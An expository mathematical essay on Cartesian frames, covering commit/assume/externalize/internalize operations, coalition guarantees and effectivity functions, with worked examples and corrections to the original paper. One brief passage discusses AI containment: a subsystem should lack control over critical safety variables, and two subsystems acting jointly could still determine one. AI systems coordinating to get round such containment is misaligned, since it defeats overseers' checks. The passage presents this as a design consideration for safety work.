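| **External_/B(C)** | B | A/B × E | the choice within each part moves to the environment | multiplicative subagent of C |
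| **Internal_F(C)** | F × A | E/F | the choice of a part moves to the agent | C is a multiplicative subagent of it |
| **Internal_/F(C)** | E/F × A | F | the choice within each part moves to the agent | C is a multiplicative subagent of it |

Committing and assuming leave the remaining cells unchanged. In both externalized frames, the world for q, b and e is q(b) · e. In both internalized frames, the world for a, q and f is a · q(f).

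Transposing a table turns committing into assuming and externalizing into internalizing. For example, (External_B(C))\* is Internal_B(C\*), because the options of C are the environments of C\*. Any result about committing or externalizing therefore also holds for assuming or internalizing, respectively, with agent and environment swapped.

### Four options in two pairs

Suppose Nina can travel by day train, night train, ferry or sailing boat, and the weather is either calm or stormy.

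| Nina | calm | storm |
|---|---|---|
| **day train** | d₁ | d₂ |
| **night train** | n₁ | n₂ |
| **ferry** | f₁ | f₂ |
| **sailing boat** | s₁ | s₂ |

Let B have two parts, "rail" and "sea". There are 2 × 2 = 4 ways to pick one train and one boat, so A/B has four elements. If Nina's employer decides between rail and sea, she faces External_B(C):

| External_B(C) | rail, calm | rail, storm | sea, calm | sea, storm |
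|---|---|---|---|---|
| **day train, ferry** | d₁ | d₂ | f₁ | f₂ |
| **day train, sailing boat** | d₁ | d₂ | s₁ | s₂ |
| **night train, ferry** | n₁ | n₂ | f₁ | f₂ |
| **night train, sailing boat** | n₁ | n₂ | s₁ | s₂ |

If Nina decides between rail and sea and a travel agent does the rest, she faces External_/B(C). It has two rows and eight columns, one for each of the travel agent's four plans in each kind of weather. In calm weather, its columns are these:

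| External_/B(C), calm half | day train, ferry | day train, sailing boat | night train, ferry | night train, sailing boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **rail** | d₁ | d₁ | n₁ | n₁ |
| **sea** | f₁ | s₁ | f₁ | s₁ |

The 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames* describes the two halves of such a choice as two players on a team. Player 1 can only narrow the team's behaviour to a set of possibilities, so the paper represents this player by the partition. Player 2 then chooses one member of that set, and the paper represents this player by the functions in A/B.

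The two players have 4 × 2 = 8 pairs of choices, but there are only four ways to travel, and each appears twice. For example, if Player 1 picks rail, Nina takes the day train whether Player 2 has planned "day train, ferry" or "day train, sailing boat", because the plan for the sea makes no difference. After merging duplicates, we have Nina's original table.

The same argument works for any frame. Consider the table with options A/B × B, environments E, and q(b) · e in its cells. The row for (q, b) is a copy of the row q(b) of C. Every row of C appears, since for any option a we can take the part b that contains a and any function q with q(b) = a. The table is therefore equivalent to C. Moving B into its columns gives External_B(C), and moving A/B into its columns gives External_/B(C). Both frames therefore satisfy the externalizing definition of a multiplicative subagent, and they are sisters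 in C.

A footnote to the proof in *Cartesian Frames* makes the stronger claim that the morphisms between the two tables are bijective and the tables therefore isomorphic. Nina's journey is a counterexample, because no bijection can match eight rows with four. If C has any options, the claim holds only for the two trivial partitions, in which B has just one part or every part has just one element. In all other cases, some part has at least two elements and there is at least one other part. An option in the other part then appears at least twice, once for each answer that Player 2 could have prepared for the first. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, which needs only equivalence.

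### Versions that apply to every frame

To use these definitions, we have to point at particular rows or columns. "Give up the third row" means something different in every table, and nothing at all in a table with two rows. Garrabrant therefore defines a second version of all eight operations, which starts from sets and partitions of worlds. A set S of worlds gives the committing and assuming operations:

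- Commit_S(C) keeps the rows that lie entirely inside S, and Commit_∖S(C) keeps all the other rows.
- Assume_S(C) keeps the columns that lie entirely inside S, and Assume_∖S(C) keeps all the other columns.

The remaining operations are defined using a partition V of W. External_V(C) is External_B(C), where B groups two options together if, in every environment, they lead to the same part of V, even if they lead to different worlds. Internal_V(C) is Internal_F(C), where F groups two environments together if, for every option, they lead to the same part of V. With the same B and F, External_/V(C) is External_/B(C) and Internal_/V(C) is Internal_/F(C).

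If V separates the worlds where Nina goes by rail from those where she goes by sea, B has two parts, the pair of rail options and the pair of sea options. If V separates calm worlds from stormy ones, B has a single part containing all four options, because none of them affects the weather.

These versions give equivalent results for equivalent frames. Duplicate rows contain the same worlds, so committing keeps all of them or none, and externalizing puts them in the same part. If two functions in A/B differ only in which duplicate they pick, they produce duplicate rows in External_V(C) and duplicate columns in External_/V(C). The same holds for assuming and internalizing by duality.

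The 2021 paper states this property for the versions defined from A and E, but it is hard to interpret there. A subset of C's options is usually not a subset of an equivalent frame's options. A partition of A can also put two duplicate rows in different parts, in which case it corresponds to no partition of the table with duplicate rows merged.

### Outside S, or inside its complement

Committing to avoid a subset X of the options is the same as committing to the complement of X, but committing to avoid a set S of worlds can differ from committing to the complement of S. An example is the driver with three roads, where each world is a number for how much the driver likes the result and S is {5, 6, 7}.

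| Road | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **country road** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Commit_S keeps the highway and the country road, which both guarantee at least a 5. Commit_∖S keeps the seaside route. But committing to the complement of S, which contains only the world 1, leaves no road, because no road guarantees a bad drive.

The two commitments differ here because the seaside route's row contains worlds both inside and outside S. Commit_∖S rules out only the options that guarantee S, so the agent keeps every option that leaves the environment a way to avoid S. In a frame with at least one environment, the two commitments agree exactly when no row is mixed in this way.

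For the umbrella agent U, committing and assuming are useful for different sets of worlds.

| | S is "the agent has an umbrella" | S is "it rains" |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit_S(U)** | one row, "umbrella" | no rows, so equivalent to 0 |
| **Assume_S(U)** | no columns, so equivalent to ⊤ | R, the frame where it is certainly raining |

The agent can commit to taking an umbrella but not to rain. We can assume that it rains, but assuming that the agent takes an umbrella deletes every column, because no weather guarantees it. In general, if an agent can prevent S, assuming S leaves no environments, because the row that prevents S has a world outside S in every column.

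### How an assumption restores control

When U gained a column for a meteor, its agent lost control over every set of worlds. The following agent can base its umbrella choice on the weather, but it also controls no set of worlds, because every row still contains the meteor world m.

| | rain | sun | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | us | m |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns | m |
| **umbrella only in rain** | ur | ns | m |
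| **umbrella only in sun** | nr | us | m |

Assume_∖{m} deletes the columns that consist entirely of m, here only the third. Each row then has two worlds, and the two worlds it lacks form another row. The agent therefore controls four sets: {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns} and {nr, us}. These include the two that U controls.

We have narrowed the question to what the agent controls if there is no meteor, without the agent doing anything to stop the meteor. This is usually what people mean when they say that someone controls whether they carry an umbrella.

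Assuming never takes control away, because a row that lies entirely inside or entirely outside S stays that way when we delete columns. Committing can take control away, because it deletes rows. For example, an agent that commits to taking the umbrella can no longer prevent itself from having one.

### A promise as a bystander

We can also build committing and assuming from operations we already have. Recall that 1_S is the frame of a bystander who can only watch, with a promise that the world will be in S. For any frame C and any set S of worlds,

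Commit_S(C) ≅ 1_S ⊸ C and Assume_S(C) ≅ 1_S ⊗ C.

To prove the first, we start from the fact that the options of 1_S ⊸ C are the morphisms from 1_S to C. We saw with ensurable sets that each such morphism picks out a row a inside S, and that every row inside S gives such a morphism. The row determines the whole morphism, because the morphism must send each environment e to the world a · e. The options of 1_S ⊸ C therefore correspond one-to-one to the rows inside S.

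Each environment of 1_S ⊸ C pairs the bystander's only option with an environment of C, so the environments are those of C with an extra label. The world for a and e is a · e, as in C, so the frame is Commit_S(C) up to relabelling.

The second formula follows by duality. Assume_S(C) is the dual of Commit_S(C\*), which we have just shown is 1_S ⊸ C\*. By the identity C ⊸ D ≅ (C ⊗ D\*)\*, this is (1_S ⊗ C)\*, whose dual is 1_S ⊗ C.

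The formula for assuming can naturally be read as an agent teaming up with a bystander who has been given a promise. The promise must hold for the whole team, and the bystander contributes no choices, so the team is the original agent together with the promise.

The formula for committing, 1_S ⊸ C, is less intuitive. We can picture it as C with a hole in the shape of a promise that S will happen. The promise fits only if S happens in every environment, so the agent has to restrict itself to options that guarantee S.

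The correspondence between the tensor and the internal hom now links the two operations. There is a morphism from C ⊗ 1_S to D exactly when there is one from C to 1_S ⊸ D. In other words,

there is a morphism from Assume_S(C) to D if and only if there is a morphism from C to Commit_S(D).

For example, let C be U, S be "it rains", and D be ⊥, the agent that picks the world. Assume_S(U) is R, which has a morphism to ⊥. Commit_S(⊥) is an agent that can pick any rainy world, and U has a morphism to it. So the comparison gives the same result whether we promise the weaker agent rain or require the stronger agent to make it rain.

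### Doing the same thing twice

An operation is *idempotent* if applying it a second time changes nothing. When defined from worlds, all eight operations are idempotent up to isomorphism.

This is easy to check for committing and assuming. After Commit_S, every row lies inside S, so a second Commit_S deletes nothing. After Commit_∖S, every row contains a world outside S, and this remains true on a second application because the columns haven't changed, so Commit_∖S deletes nothing more. The argument for assuming is the same with rows and columns exchanged.

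For externalizing, we return to Nina and let V be the partition of worlds into rail worlds and sea worlds. In External_V(C), her employer has already chosen between rail and sea, so in each column all her options lead to the same part of V. If we externalize V again, all her options are in a single part. Choosing one element from that part is the same as choosing an option, so the table doesn't change.

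In External_/V(C), Nina's two options, "rail" and "sea", lead to different parts of V, so each forms its own part in the partition of her options. Only one function then picks an element from each part. Externalizing again moves this function into the environment, which only adds a label. By duality, internalizing is also idempotent.

*Cartesian Frames* claims that the versions defined from A and E are idempotent, on the grounds that a choice we have externalized is already external when we try to externalize it again. This explanation works for a partition of W, which identifies "the same choice" in both tables. But with a partition B of A, the second step isn't defined, because the options of External_B(C) are functions in A/B, and B doesn't partition a set of functions. Committing to a subset X can be done twice, because X is a subset of itself. The paper's claim also switches the two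 sides, applying assuming to a subset of A and externalizing to a partition of E.

### Picking the weather, then seeing it

In U, the agent doesn't know the weather. We can turn it into one that sees the weather by internalizing and then externalizing the weather. Let V be the partition of the four umbrella worlds into rainy and sunny ones.

The two environments, rain and sun, lead to different parts of V, so F has two parts with one environment each. E/F therefore contains only one function, and Internal_V(U) has 2 × 2 = 4 options and one environment.

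| Internal_V(U) | the only environment |
|---|---|
| **rain, umbrella** | ur |
| **rain, no umbrella** | nr |
| **sun, umbrella** | us |
| **sun, no umbrella** | ns |

This agent picks the weather and the umbrella together. Now we externalize the weather. The first two options always lead to rain and the last two to sun, so they form two parts with two options each. The agent's new options are the four ways to choose one option from each part, and the environment chooses the part.

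| External_V(Internal_V(U)) | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella, umbrella** | ur | us |
| **umbrella, no umbrella** | ur | ns |
| **no umbrella, umbrella** | nr | us |
| **no umbrella, no umbrella** | nr | ns |

This is the product R & S. The agent no longer controls the weather, but it still has a separate answer for each kind of weather, so it can respond as if it had seen which kind it was.

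Externalizing alone doesn't have this effect. A reader conjectured that an agent can always observe V in External_V(C), reasoning that it has a separate answer for each part of B. A reply pointed out that U is a counterexample. Both of the agent's options lead to rain when it rains and to sun when the sun shines, so they belong to the same part of B. Since B has only one part, externalizing leaves U unchanged, and the agent still can't observe the weather. The reader had at first put "umbrella" and "no umbrella" in separate parts. That would have left the agent with only one option, and an agent with one option can trivially observe everything.

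The conjecture does hold if we internalize first. In Internal_V(C), each of the agent's options leads to the same part of V in every environment, because the agent now makes any choice about V that the environment used to make. When we externalize V, we group the options by the part they lead to. The environment picks the part, and the agent chooses an option for each part independently, as in a product, so it can observe V.

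If the agent has at least one option, it can observe a finite partition V exactly when C ≃ External_V(Internal_V(C)). One direction follows from what we have just shown. For the other, if the agent can observe V, the environment alone determines which part of V the world falls in, and moving that choice into the agent and back out restores the same table.

When the agent determines V, the sequence removes that control. Let V separate the worlds with an umbrella from those without. Internalizing V leaves U unchanged, because the weather doesn't affect whether the agent has an umbrella. Externalizing V then moves the agent's whole choice into the environment and leaves one row with the four worlds ur, us, nr and ns. The resulting agent can observe whether it has an umbrella but cannot change it.

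### Why internalizing is not an inverse

Internalizing and externalizing do not generally undo each other, although *Cartesian Frames* introduces internalizing as the inverse of externalizing. We have just seen that internalizing and then externalizing the weather turns U into R & S. Externalizing the weather first leaves U unchanged, and internalizing it then gives the agent who picks the weather.

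Even a choice that really was the agent's may not return intact. If we externalize Alice's move in the prisoner's dilemma, where the worlds are her payoffs, she has one row left:

| | cooperate, Bob cooperates | cooperate, Bob defects | defect, Bob cooperates | defect, Bob defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice's only option** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

To internalize the move again, we sort these columns into two parts, {2, 0} and {3, 1}. The agent chooses a part, and the environment chooses one payoff from each part. That gives 2 × 2 = 4 environments, whereas Alice's original frame had two. The result is the sum of Alice's two commitments, including that sum's two spurious columns.

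Once her move is part of the environment, the one-row table doesn't show that the columns with 2 and 3 contain the same move by Bob, so internalizing allows every combination. If Bob had only one possible move, there would be nothing to recombine, and externalizing and then internalizing would restore her frame.

### Decisions in the past

Garrabrant also uses externalizing to represent the passage of time. When an agent has made some of its decisions, we can externalize them and look at the frame of the decisions that remain.

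Suppose someone puts on boots or sandals, looks out of the window, and then decides whether to take an umbrella. Each world specifies the shoes, the umbrella and the weather. There are two choices of shoes and four umbrella policies, so the frame has eight options, and its environments are rain and sun. The agent can't observe the weather in this frame, because that would require an option that combines boots in the rain with sandals in the sun, and it chooses its shoes before it looks.

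Now we externalize the shoes. The options form two parts, one for boots and one for sandals, with four umbrella policies in each. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 choice functions and 2 × 2 = 4 environments, which are the combinations of shoes and weather. The functions cover all 16 ways to specify whether to take an umbrella in each environment. The agent can now observe the weather, and it no longer controls its shoes. Similarly, as a game proceeds, a chess player loses control over the moves she has made and becomes able to respond to the moves her opponent has made.

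Committing could also represent the same moment. If the agent commits to boots, four options and two environments remain, and the agent can still observe the weather. But committing removes the sandals from the table, whereas externalizing keeps them as something that might have happened. Committing is therefore suited to describing what follows from one choice of footwear, and externalizing to describing the later decision across both choices.

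### Corrections and machine checking

Readers found several mistakes in the first version of these definitions and proofs. For example, it described the frame after an assumption as an additive sub-environment of the original frame, when the reverse is true.

Another correction concerned the proof that externalizing is idempotent. One step assumes that externalizing V changes nothing if all of an agent's options agree about V in every environment. This requires the agent to have at least one option. With no options, the agreement holds trivially, but B has no parts and A/B still contains one function, the empty one. Externalizing therefore turns 0, which can guarantee nothing, into ⊤, which can guarantee everything. Idempotence still holds, because externalizing ⊤ gives ⊤ again.

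Most of the other corrections fixed misprints, such as a missing prime or the wrong variable. At least one misprint remains, in the claim that External_V leaves a frame unchanged when the agent's options all differ from one another with respect to V. U is a counterexample when V describes the umbrella, since externalizing V leaves U with only one row. The proof that follows is about External_/V, for which the claim is true.

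One reader set out to formalize the results in higher-order logic (HOL), a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. The formalization required the objects of a category to form a set. But the collection of frames is too large to represent this way if the theory allows infinite sets of options and also includes, for any two frames, the frame whose options are the morphisms between them. The reader asked whether much would be lost by allowing only finite frames. Garrabrant, who had mostly imagined finite cases, thought not. A possible exception is a future extension to game theory, where an agent might choose among infinitely many mixed strategies, which assign probabilities to actions.

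Applying the operations in this section to a finite frame always produces a finite frame. If A and E are finite, so are A/B, E/F, and all the sets of options and environments built from them. Another reader entered an example into Avalog, an experimental automated theorem prover, and described the result as still very basic.

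## What coalitions can guarantee and what the operations leave out

Ensurable sets give a direct way to compare the agents that the operations build. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be Alice's and Bob's frames, each with at least one environment.

| Frame | Sets of worlds its agent can ensure |
|---|---|
| **C ⊕ D** | every set that Alice or Bob can ensure |
| **C & D** | every set that both Alice and Bob can ensure |
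| **C ⊗ D** | every intersection of a set Alice can ensure with a set Bob can ensure, and sometimes more |
| **C ⅋ D** | only sets that both can ensure, and often fewer |

Because each frame has an environment, the sum is one of its own sub-sums, and we have already seen what those can ensure.

In the product, the row for (a, b) consists of the worlds in row a and those in row b, so it lies inside a set exactly when both rows do.

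In the umbrella worlds, R's agent can ensure any set that contains a rainy world, and S's agent can ensure any set that contains a sunny one. Each can ensure 12 of the 16 sets of worlds. The sum's agent can ensure all 15 nonempty sets, while the product's agent can ensure only the nine that contain both a rainy and a sunny world. U's agent can ensure seven of those nine. Only an agent that sees the weather can ensure the other two, {ur, ns} and {nr, us}.

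For the tensor, suppose Alice can ensure X with option a, and Bob can ensure Y with option b. In every environment of the team, the pair (a, b) leads to a world that appears in both row a and row b, so that world is in both X and Y. The team can therefore ensure X ∩ Y.

This proof doesn't assume that Alice and Bob are separate. If X and Y have no worlds in common, the team can ensure the empty set, which is possible only for an agent with no environments. The earlier result about overlapping agents is therefore a special case.

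An option (g, h) of the par gives Bob an option g(e) for each of Alice's environments e. If (g, h) guarantees X, then so does each g(e), and by symmetry Alice also has an option that guarantees X. The converse fails, since the umbrella agent U can guarantee seven sets, but U ⅋ U has no options and so can't guarantee any.

### Guarantees that neither member has a share in

When the worlds record who voted for the party, Jack can ensure that the world is one of the four containing J, and Kate can ensure that it is one of the four containing K. The intersection is {JK, JKL}, and both of these worlds have a party. When the worlds specify only whether there is a party, each of them can ensure only {Y, N}, so the intersection is also {Y, N}. The tensor can't guarantee more because of its column "never", even though Jack and Kate together can guarantee a party under majority rule.

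The tensor sometimes guarantees more than the intersections. Suppose Alice and Bob can each bring a chair to a room that has none, and each world is a number of chairs in the room.

| Alice | Bob brings none | Bob brings one |
|---|---|---|
| **none** | 0 | 1 |
| **one** | 1 | 2 |

Bob's table is the same with the names exchanged. Each of them can ensure {0, 1} or {1, 2}, so the smallest intersections are {0, 1}, {1} and {1, 2}. If both bring a chair, we can conclude from these only that there will be at least one. But the tensor has a single environment, and its agent can guarantee two.

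To see why, suppose both bring a chair and the result is 1. In Alice's row "one", the world 1 appears only under "Bob brings none", so if she had come without her chair, the result would have been 0. But Bob's row "one" doesn't contain 0. The tensor rules this environment out by comparing whole columns, which requires more information than a list of guarantees contains.

### Coalition logic

Game theorists describe the powers of groups with an *effectivity function*, which lists the sets of outcomes that each coalition of players can force. Moulin and Peleg's *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (1982) uses such functions to describe the blocking power of coalitions in a voting committee. Marc Pauly later developed coalition logic, a formal language for reasoning about these powers. His *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002) begins with a problem that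 also arises for the tensor. If we know only that one player can bring about one state and a second player can bring about another, we can't tell what happens when both act at once, so Pauly's model assigns an outcome to every combination of actions.

In *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, Pauly (2001) calls an effectivity function *superadditive* if, whenever two coalitions have no members in common and one can force X and the other Y, together they can force X ∩ Y.

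The tensor result also applies to coalitions in a game. Every coalition has a frame whose options are its members' joint actions and whose environments are the joint actions of everyone else. If two coalitions have no members in common, the frame of their union is a sub-tensor of their two frames. A sub-tensor can only delete columns (environments) from the full tensor, which never removes a guarantee. So if one coalition can ensure X and the other can ensure Y, their union can ensure X ∩ Y, as the full tensor can.

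In coalition logic, one checks whether two coalitions overlap by comparing their lists of members. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) shows that a coalition and its complement can't force contradictory outcomes, because by superadditivity they could then force the empty set together, which a separate condition forbids. The theory of Cartesian frames has neither lists of members nor this condition. Contradictory guarantees produce ⊤, and the modeller has to notice the contradiction.

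Superadditivity is also close to the only general law about coalitions. Pauly calls an effectivity function *playable* if it is superadditive, preserves guarantees when sets grow, and meets three simple conditions about the empty set, the set of all outcomes, and the coalition of everyone. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, in *Strategic games and truly playable effectivity functions*, found that playable functions and functions that come from games differ in some cases with infinitely many states, although the two were supposed to match exactly. Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2009), in *On effectivity functions of game forms*, state a similar result, that a function comes from a game exactly when it is superadditive and monotone.

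So we generally can't calculate a coalition's power from the powers of its members, and an effectivity function lists it separately. In the coarse vote, the list has one entry for Jack, one for Kate, and one for the two together, who can force either result. Pauly uses effectivity functions to characterize majority votes, requiring that every majority be able to force whatever the whole group can. Listing each coalition's power avoids the tensor's extra columns, but we have to know the voting rule before writing the list, and a group of ten people has 1,024 coalitions.

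Pauly also proves that a group can always do more than its members can individually, unless one of them is a dictator. Suppose a game has at least two possible outcomes, and for every set of outcomes that all the players can force together, some player can force it alone. Take any two different outcomes, w and w′. All the players together can pick either one, so some player can force w and some player can force w′. These must be the same player, because two different players could otherwise force both outcomes at once. That player can therefore force every outcome and is a dictator. In terms of frames, a supervisor who can take over only one player at a time is weaker than the whole team in every game without a dictator.

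### A law that may never pass

One of Pauly's examples is a political body with six members. Members 2, 3 and 4 form a committee that decides by majority which of two versions of a law to propose. All six then vote on the proposal, and member 1, the chair, breaks ties. If they reject it, the committee chooses again, possibly proposing the same version, so the process may go on forever.

Pauly describes this with separate notions of what a coalition can force eventually and what it can force if the process ends. A frame needs only ordinary ensurable sets, because each world is a whole history and can include an endless stalemate. With three worlds, "version 1", "version 2" and "stalemate", the guarantees are these:

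| Coalition | Smallest sets it can ensure |
|---|---|
| **1, 2, 3** | {version 1}, {version 2}, {stalemate} |
| **2, 3, 4** | {version 1, stalemate}, {version 2, stalemate} |
| **1, 4, 5** | {version 1, version 2}, {stalemate} |
| **4, 5, 6** | only the set of all three worlds |

Superadditivity holds here, as it does in a single vote. Members 2 and 3 control the proposals, so they can ensure {version 1, stalemate}. Members 1, 5 and 6 can pass any proposal, so they can ensure {version 1, version 2}. Together, the five of them can ensure version 1.

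The list omits one useful strategy. Members 1, 4 and 5 can vote for version 1 whenever the committee proposes it and against version 2, which leads to either version 1 or a stalemate. This adds no new guarantee, since the coalition can already ensure a stalemate. But if its members like version 1 best and version 2 least, the strategy is never worse for them than blocking everything, and it may get them the law they want. Pauly makes the same point with a smaller pair of games and concludes that when preferences matter, one may not want to treat games with equal effectivity functions as the same. A frame has a row for each such strategy.

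### Having no say, alone and together

An agent that controls nothing can still have some power, as the umbrella agent did after we added the meteor. Wang's classification makes this precise by asking separately whether a coalition can force a property and whether it can force the property's negation. Applied to the umbrella agent, it gives these numbers of sets:

| Wang's term | Can ensure it? | Can prevent it? | U | U with a meteor column |
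|---|---|---|---|---|
| **full control** | yes | yes | 2 | 0 |
| **positive determination** | yes | no | 5 | 7 |
| **adverse determination** | no | yes | 5 | 7 |
| **full inability** | no | no | 4 | 18 |

The meteor removes full control but leaves the agent with one-sided power over 14 sets. A bystander who can only watch the same five worlds has one-sided power over just two sets, the empty set and W.

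Full inability does not carry over from individuals to teams. In the coin game, each player has full inability over whether the coins match, but together they have full control. This matters for the containment of AI systems, where Wang suggests requiring a subsystem to have full inability over critical safety variables, because a subsystem that can't cause a breach but can guarantee that none occurs still has leverage. The coin game shows that checking each subsystem separately would not be enough, since two of them might determine the variable by acting together.

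The tensor's options are all the pairs in A × B, so any option of Alice's must be compatible with any option of Bob's. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) calls this assumption the independence of agents and develops a logic without it.

The assumption fails if Alice and Bob can each take the last seat on a bus. If "take the seat" guarantees Alice the seat in her table and Bob the seat in his, their tensor is empty. We can repair the model by replacing the option with "try to take the seat", whose result depends on what the other person does. The same logic also drops the assumptions that every coalition has an available action and that everyone's actions together fix the outcome. Frames don't require either assumption, since an agent may have no options and the outcome may depend on the weather even when everyone involved acts as a team.

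### Can a rational group have irrational members?

*Cartesian Frames* proposes judging a group by the same standard as its members. The prisoner's dilemma shows how this standard could be used to test the *independence thesis*, the claim that rational people can form an irrational group and irrational people can form a rational one.

Suppose Bob's payoffs mirror Alice's. The team of Alice and Bob has four options and one environment. Their payoffs add up to 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only one defects, and 2 if both defect. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, but the total is lowest when both follow that reasoning and highest when both ignore it and cooperate. If a rational group is one that maximizes the total, both halves of the thesis hold in this one game.

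However, we chose the total as the group's standard, and nothing in the frame requires that choice. If the standard has to come from the members' preferences, we again face the problem that Arrow's theorem describes. The proposal works best for groups with an aim of their own, such as a company that tries to make a profit whatever its employees want.

The paper's contrast with social choice theory is also weaker than it appears. It holds for Arrow's theorem, but social choice theory also includes effectivity functions, which have long described coalitions that can force outcomes that no member can force alone. Cartesian frames add to effectivity functions the individual rows and columns, along with operations for moving people between the agent and the environment.

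*Cartesian Frames* raises the further questions of how sensitive a group's success is to members whose values differ from its own, and which members it is most important to keep aligned. It compares these to questions in AI alignment. Ensurable sets give a partial answer that doesn't require modelling preferences. We can move a doubtful member into the environment and check whether the others can still ensure the group's goal. If Jack, Kate and Luke want a party and the majority decides, any two of them can guarantee it. If the vote has to be unanimous, guaranteeing it takes all three.

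### Adding preferences and probabilities

The lack of preferences is the easier gap to fill. We can rank the worlds in W or assign each one a utility without changing any of the operations. In a related project, *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces* (Vannucci, 2024) represents the rules of a game as a Chu space, then gives each player a ranking of the outcomes and requires maps between games to preserve those rankings.

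Vannucci's tables are not Cartesian frames, though. In the table for a game with simultaneous moves, each row gives one strategy for every player, each column is an outcome rather than an environment, and each cell shows whether those strategies lead to that outcome. For frames over the same worlds, the requirement about rankings would add nothing, because a morphism already matches cells that contain the same world.

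The order of the steps matters because replacing each world with its utility can coarsen the worlds, and the tensor of coarse frames may contain extra columns. If Jack and Kate care only about whether there is a party, we have to form their team before we replace the recorded votes with payoffs.

Probabilities raise a harder problem, which *Cartesian Frames* leaves open. Consider Ann and Ben's bread stall, and suppose that a dry day has a probability of 70% and that Ann thinks Ben will bring 10 loaves with a probability of 60%. If Ben's choice is independent of the weather, Ann's four columns have these probabilities:

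| | dry | wet |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben brings 10** | 42% | 18% |
| **Ben brings 30** | 28% | 12% |

Bringing 2 loaves gives the whole stall expected sales of 17 loaves, and bringing 4 gives 18.7. But when Ben joins the agent, his choice becomes one of the stall's options, so the stall's frame can't include Ann's 60%. The stall's probabilities for the weather also don't determine Ann's probabilities, because hers require a forecast of Ben's choice as well.

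The sum has a similar gap. Its environments are pairs, and the separate probabilities of the opponent's responses to chess and to lunch don't determine how often a bold player also protests at a plate. If half of Rebecca's possible opponents play boldly and half protest, the bold players and the protesters could be the same people or entirely different ones. A theory with probabilities would need rules for filling in the missing joint probabilities.

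### What counts as an agent

A frame can treat anything as an agent. Rohin Shah uses a deliberately unnatural example, in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight while the ice sheets either melt or don't.

| atmosphere | ice melts | ice stays |
|---|---|---|
| **trap sunlight** | hot | neutral |
| **let it escape** | neutral | cool |

This table is the same as Alice's table for the chairs, except for the names. The atmosphere can ensure "neutral or warmer", and its tensor with the ice sheets can ensure a hot world. The mathematics is the same as for two people furnishing a room, but nobody would conclude that the atmosphere and the ice are working together.

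Shah replies that a frame is appropriate only after we have decided to view part of the world as making choices, and that readers shouldn't expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. *Cartesian Frames* similarly adopts the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as something an agent can make true if he pleases, which assumes there is already an agent who wants things.

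The reply is fair, but it means that forming a tensor is never evidence that two things make up one agent. That evidence has to come from a test based on behaviour, such as the one that compared how well different models predicted the pollution of simulated countries. The tensor can complement such a test by describing the options a group would have if it passed.

### Why members would cooperate

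The tensor gives the team every combination of its members' options but doesn't specify how they agree on one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the team can guarantee that both cooperate, although each member would do better by defecting. So the tensor describes what Alice and Bob could do under a binding agreement.

Effectivity functions come with a partial answer, the *core*. An outcome is in the core if no coalition can force a set of outcomes that all its members prefer to it. When the core is empty, whatever outcome is agreed on, some coalition has a reason to break away.

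For example, suppose Jack, Kate and Luke decide by majority between a film, a dinner and a dance.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jack** | film | dinner | dance |
| **Kate** | dinner | dance | film |
| **Luke** | dance | film | dinner |

Any two of Jack, Kate and Luke can force any result. If the plan is a film, Kate and Luke both prefer the dance; if it is the dance, Jack and Kate both prefer dinner; and if it is dinner, Jack and Luke both prefer the film. Some pair can always replace the plan with one they both prefer, so the core is empty. Each pair has a team frame, but no team is stable. If instead the only question is whether to have a party and nobody is indifferent, the core contains whatever the majority wants.

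Moulin and Peleg study which effectivity functions have a non-empty core whatever the members' preferences are. Their work suggests a way to add an account of cooperation to frames, which is to build a frame for each coalition, work out what it can ensure, and add preferences. The frames have to be the true team frames. The coarse tensor of Jack and Kate, for example, can't guarantee a party, so using it would make them look unable to break away from a plan they both dislike.

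### How the subagents of one agent fit together

*Cartesian Frames* asks whether there is a natural way to generate a set of subagents that is closed under useful operations, and what structure such a set would have. Coalitions in a game have a simple structure, because any two have a union and an intersection, and each has a complement. The subagents of a frame are harder to organize, since one agent can be split into members in several incompatible ways.

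We can split the agent that picks one of the four umbrella worlds into a member who decides about the umbrella and a member who decides the weather. We can also split it into a member who decides about the umbrella and a "matcher", who decides whether the umbrella suits the weather. The umbrella member has a different table in each split.

| first split | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | us |
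| **no umbrella** | nr | ns |

| second split | suits the weather | doesn't suit it |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | us |
| **no umbrella** | ns | nr |

Both tables have the same ensurable sets, but there is no morphism between them in either direction. If the agent changes its mind about the umbrella, the weather stays the same in the first table, but in the second it changes with the umbrella so that the match stays the same.

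The umbrella member from the first split and the matcher from the second are both subagents of the same all-powerful agent, but they can't form a team. If the matcher chooses "suits the weather", the umbrella member would need a column with ur above ns, and the first table has no such column. Their tensor is therefore empty, even though none of their guarantees conflict.

One way to get a well-behaved set of subagents is to choose a split in advance and use only its members and their combinations. These have unions, intersections and complements, like the coalitions in a game. But this brings back the fixed list of players that frames were meant to avoid, and whether a larger set of subagents has a comparable structure is an open question.
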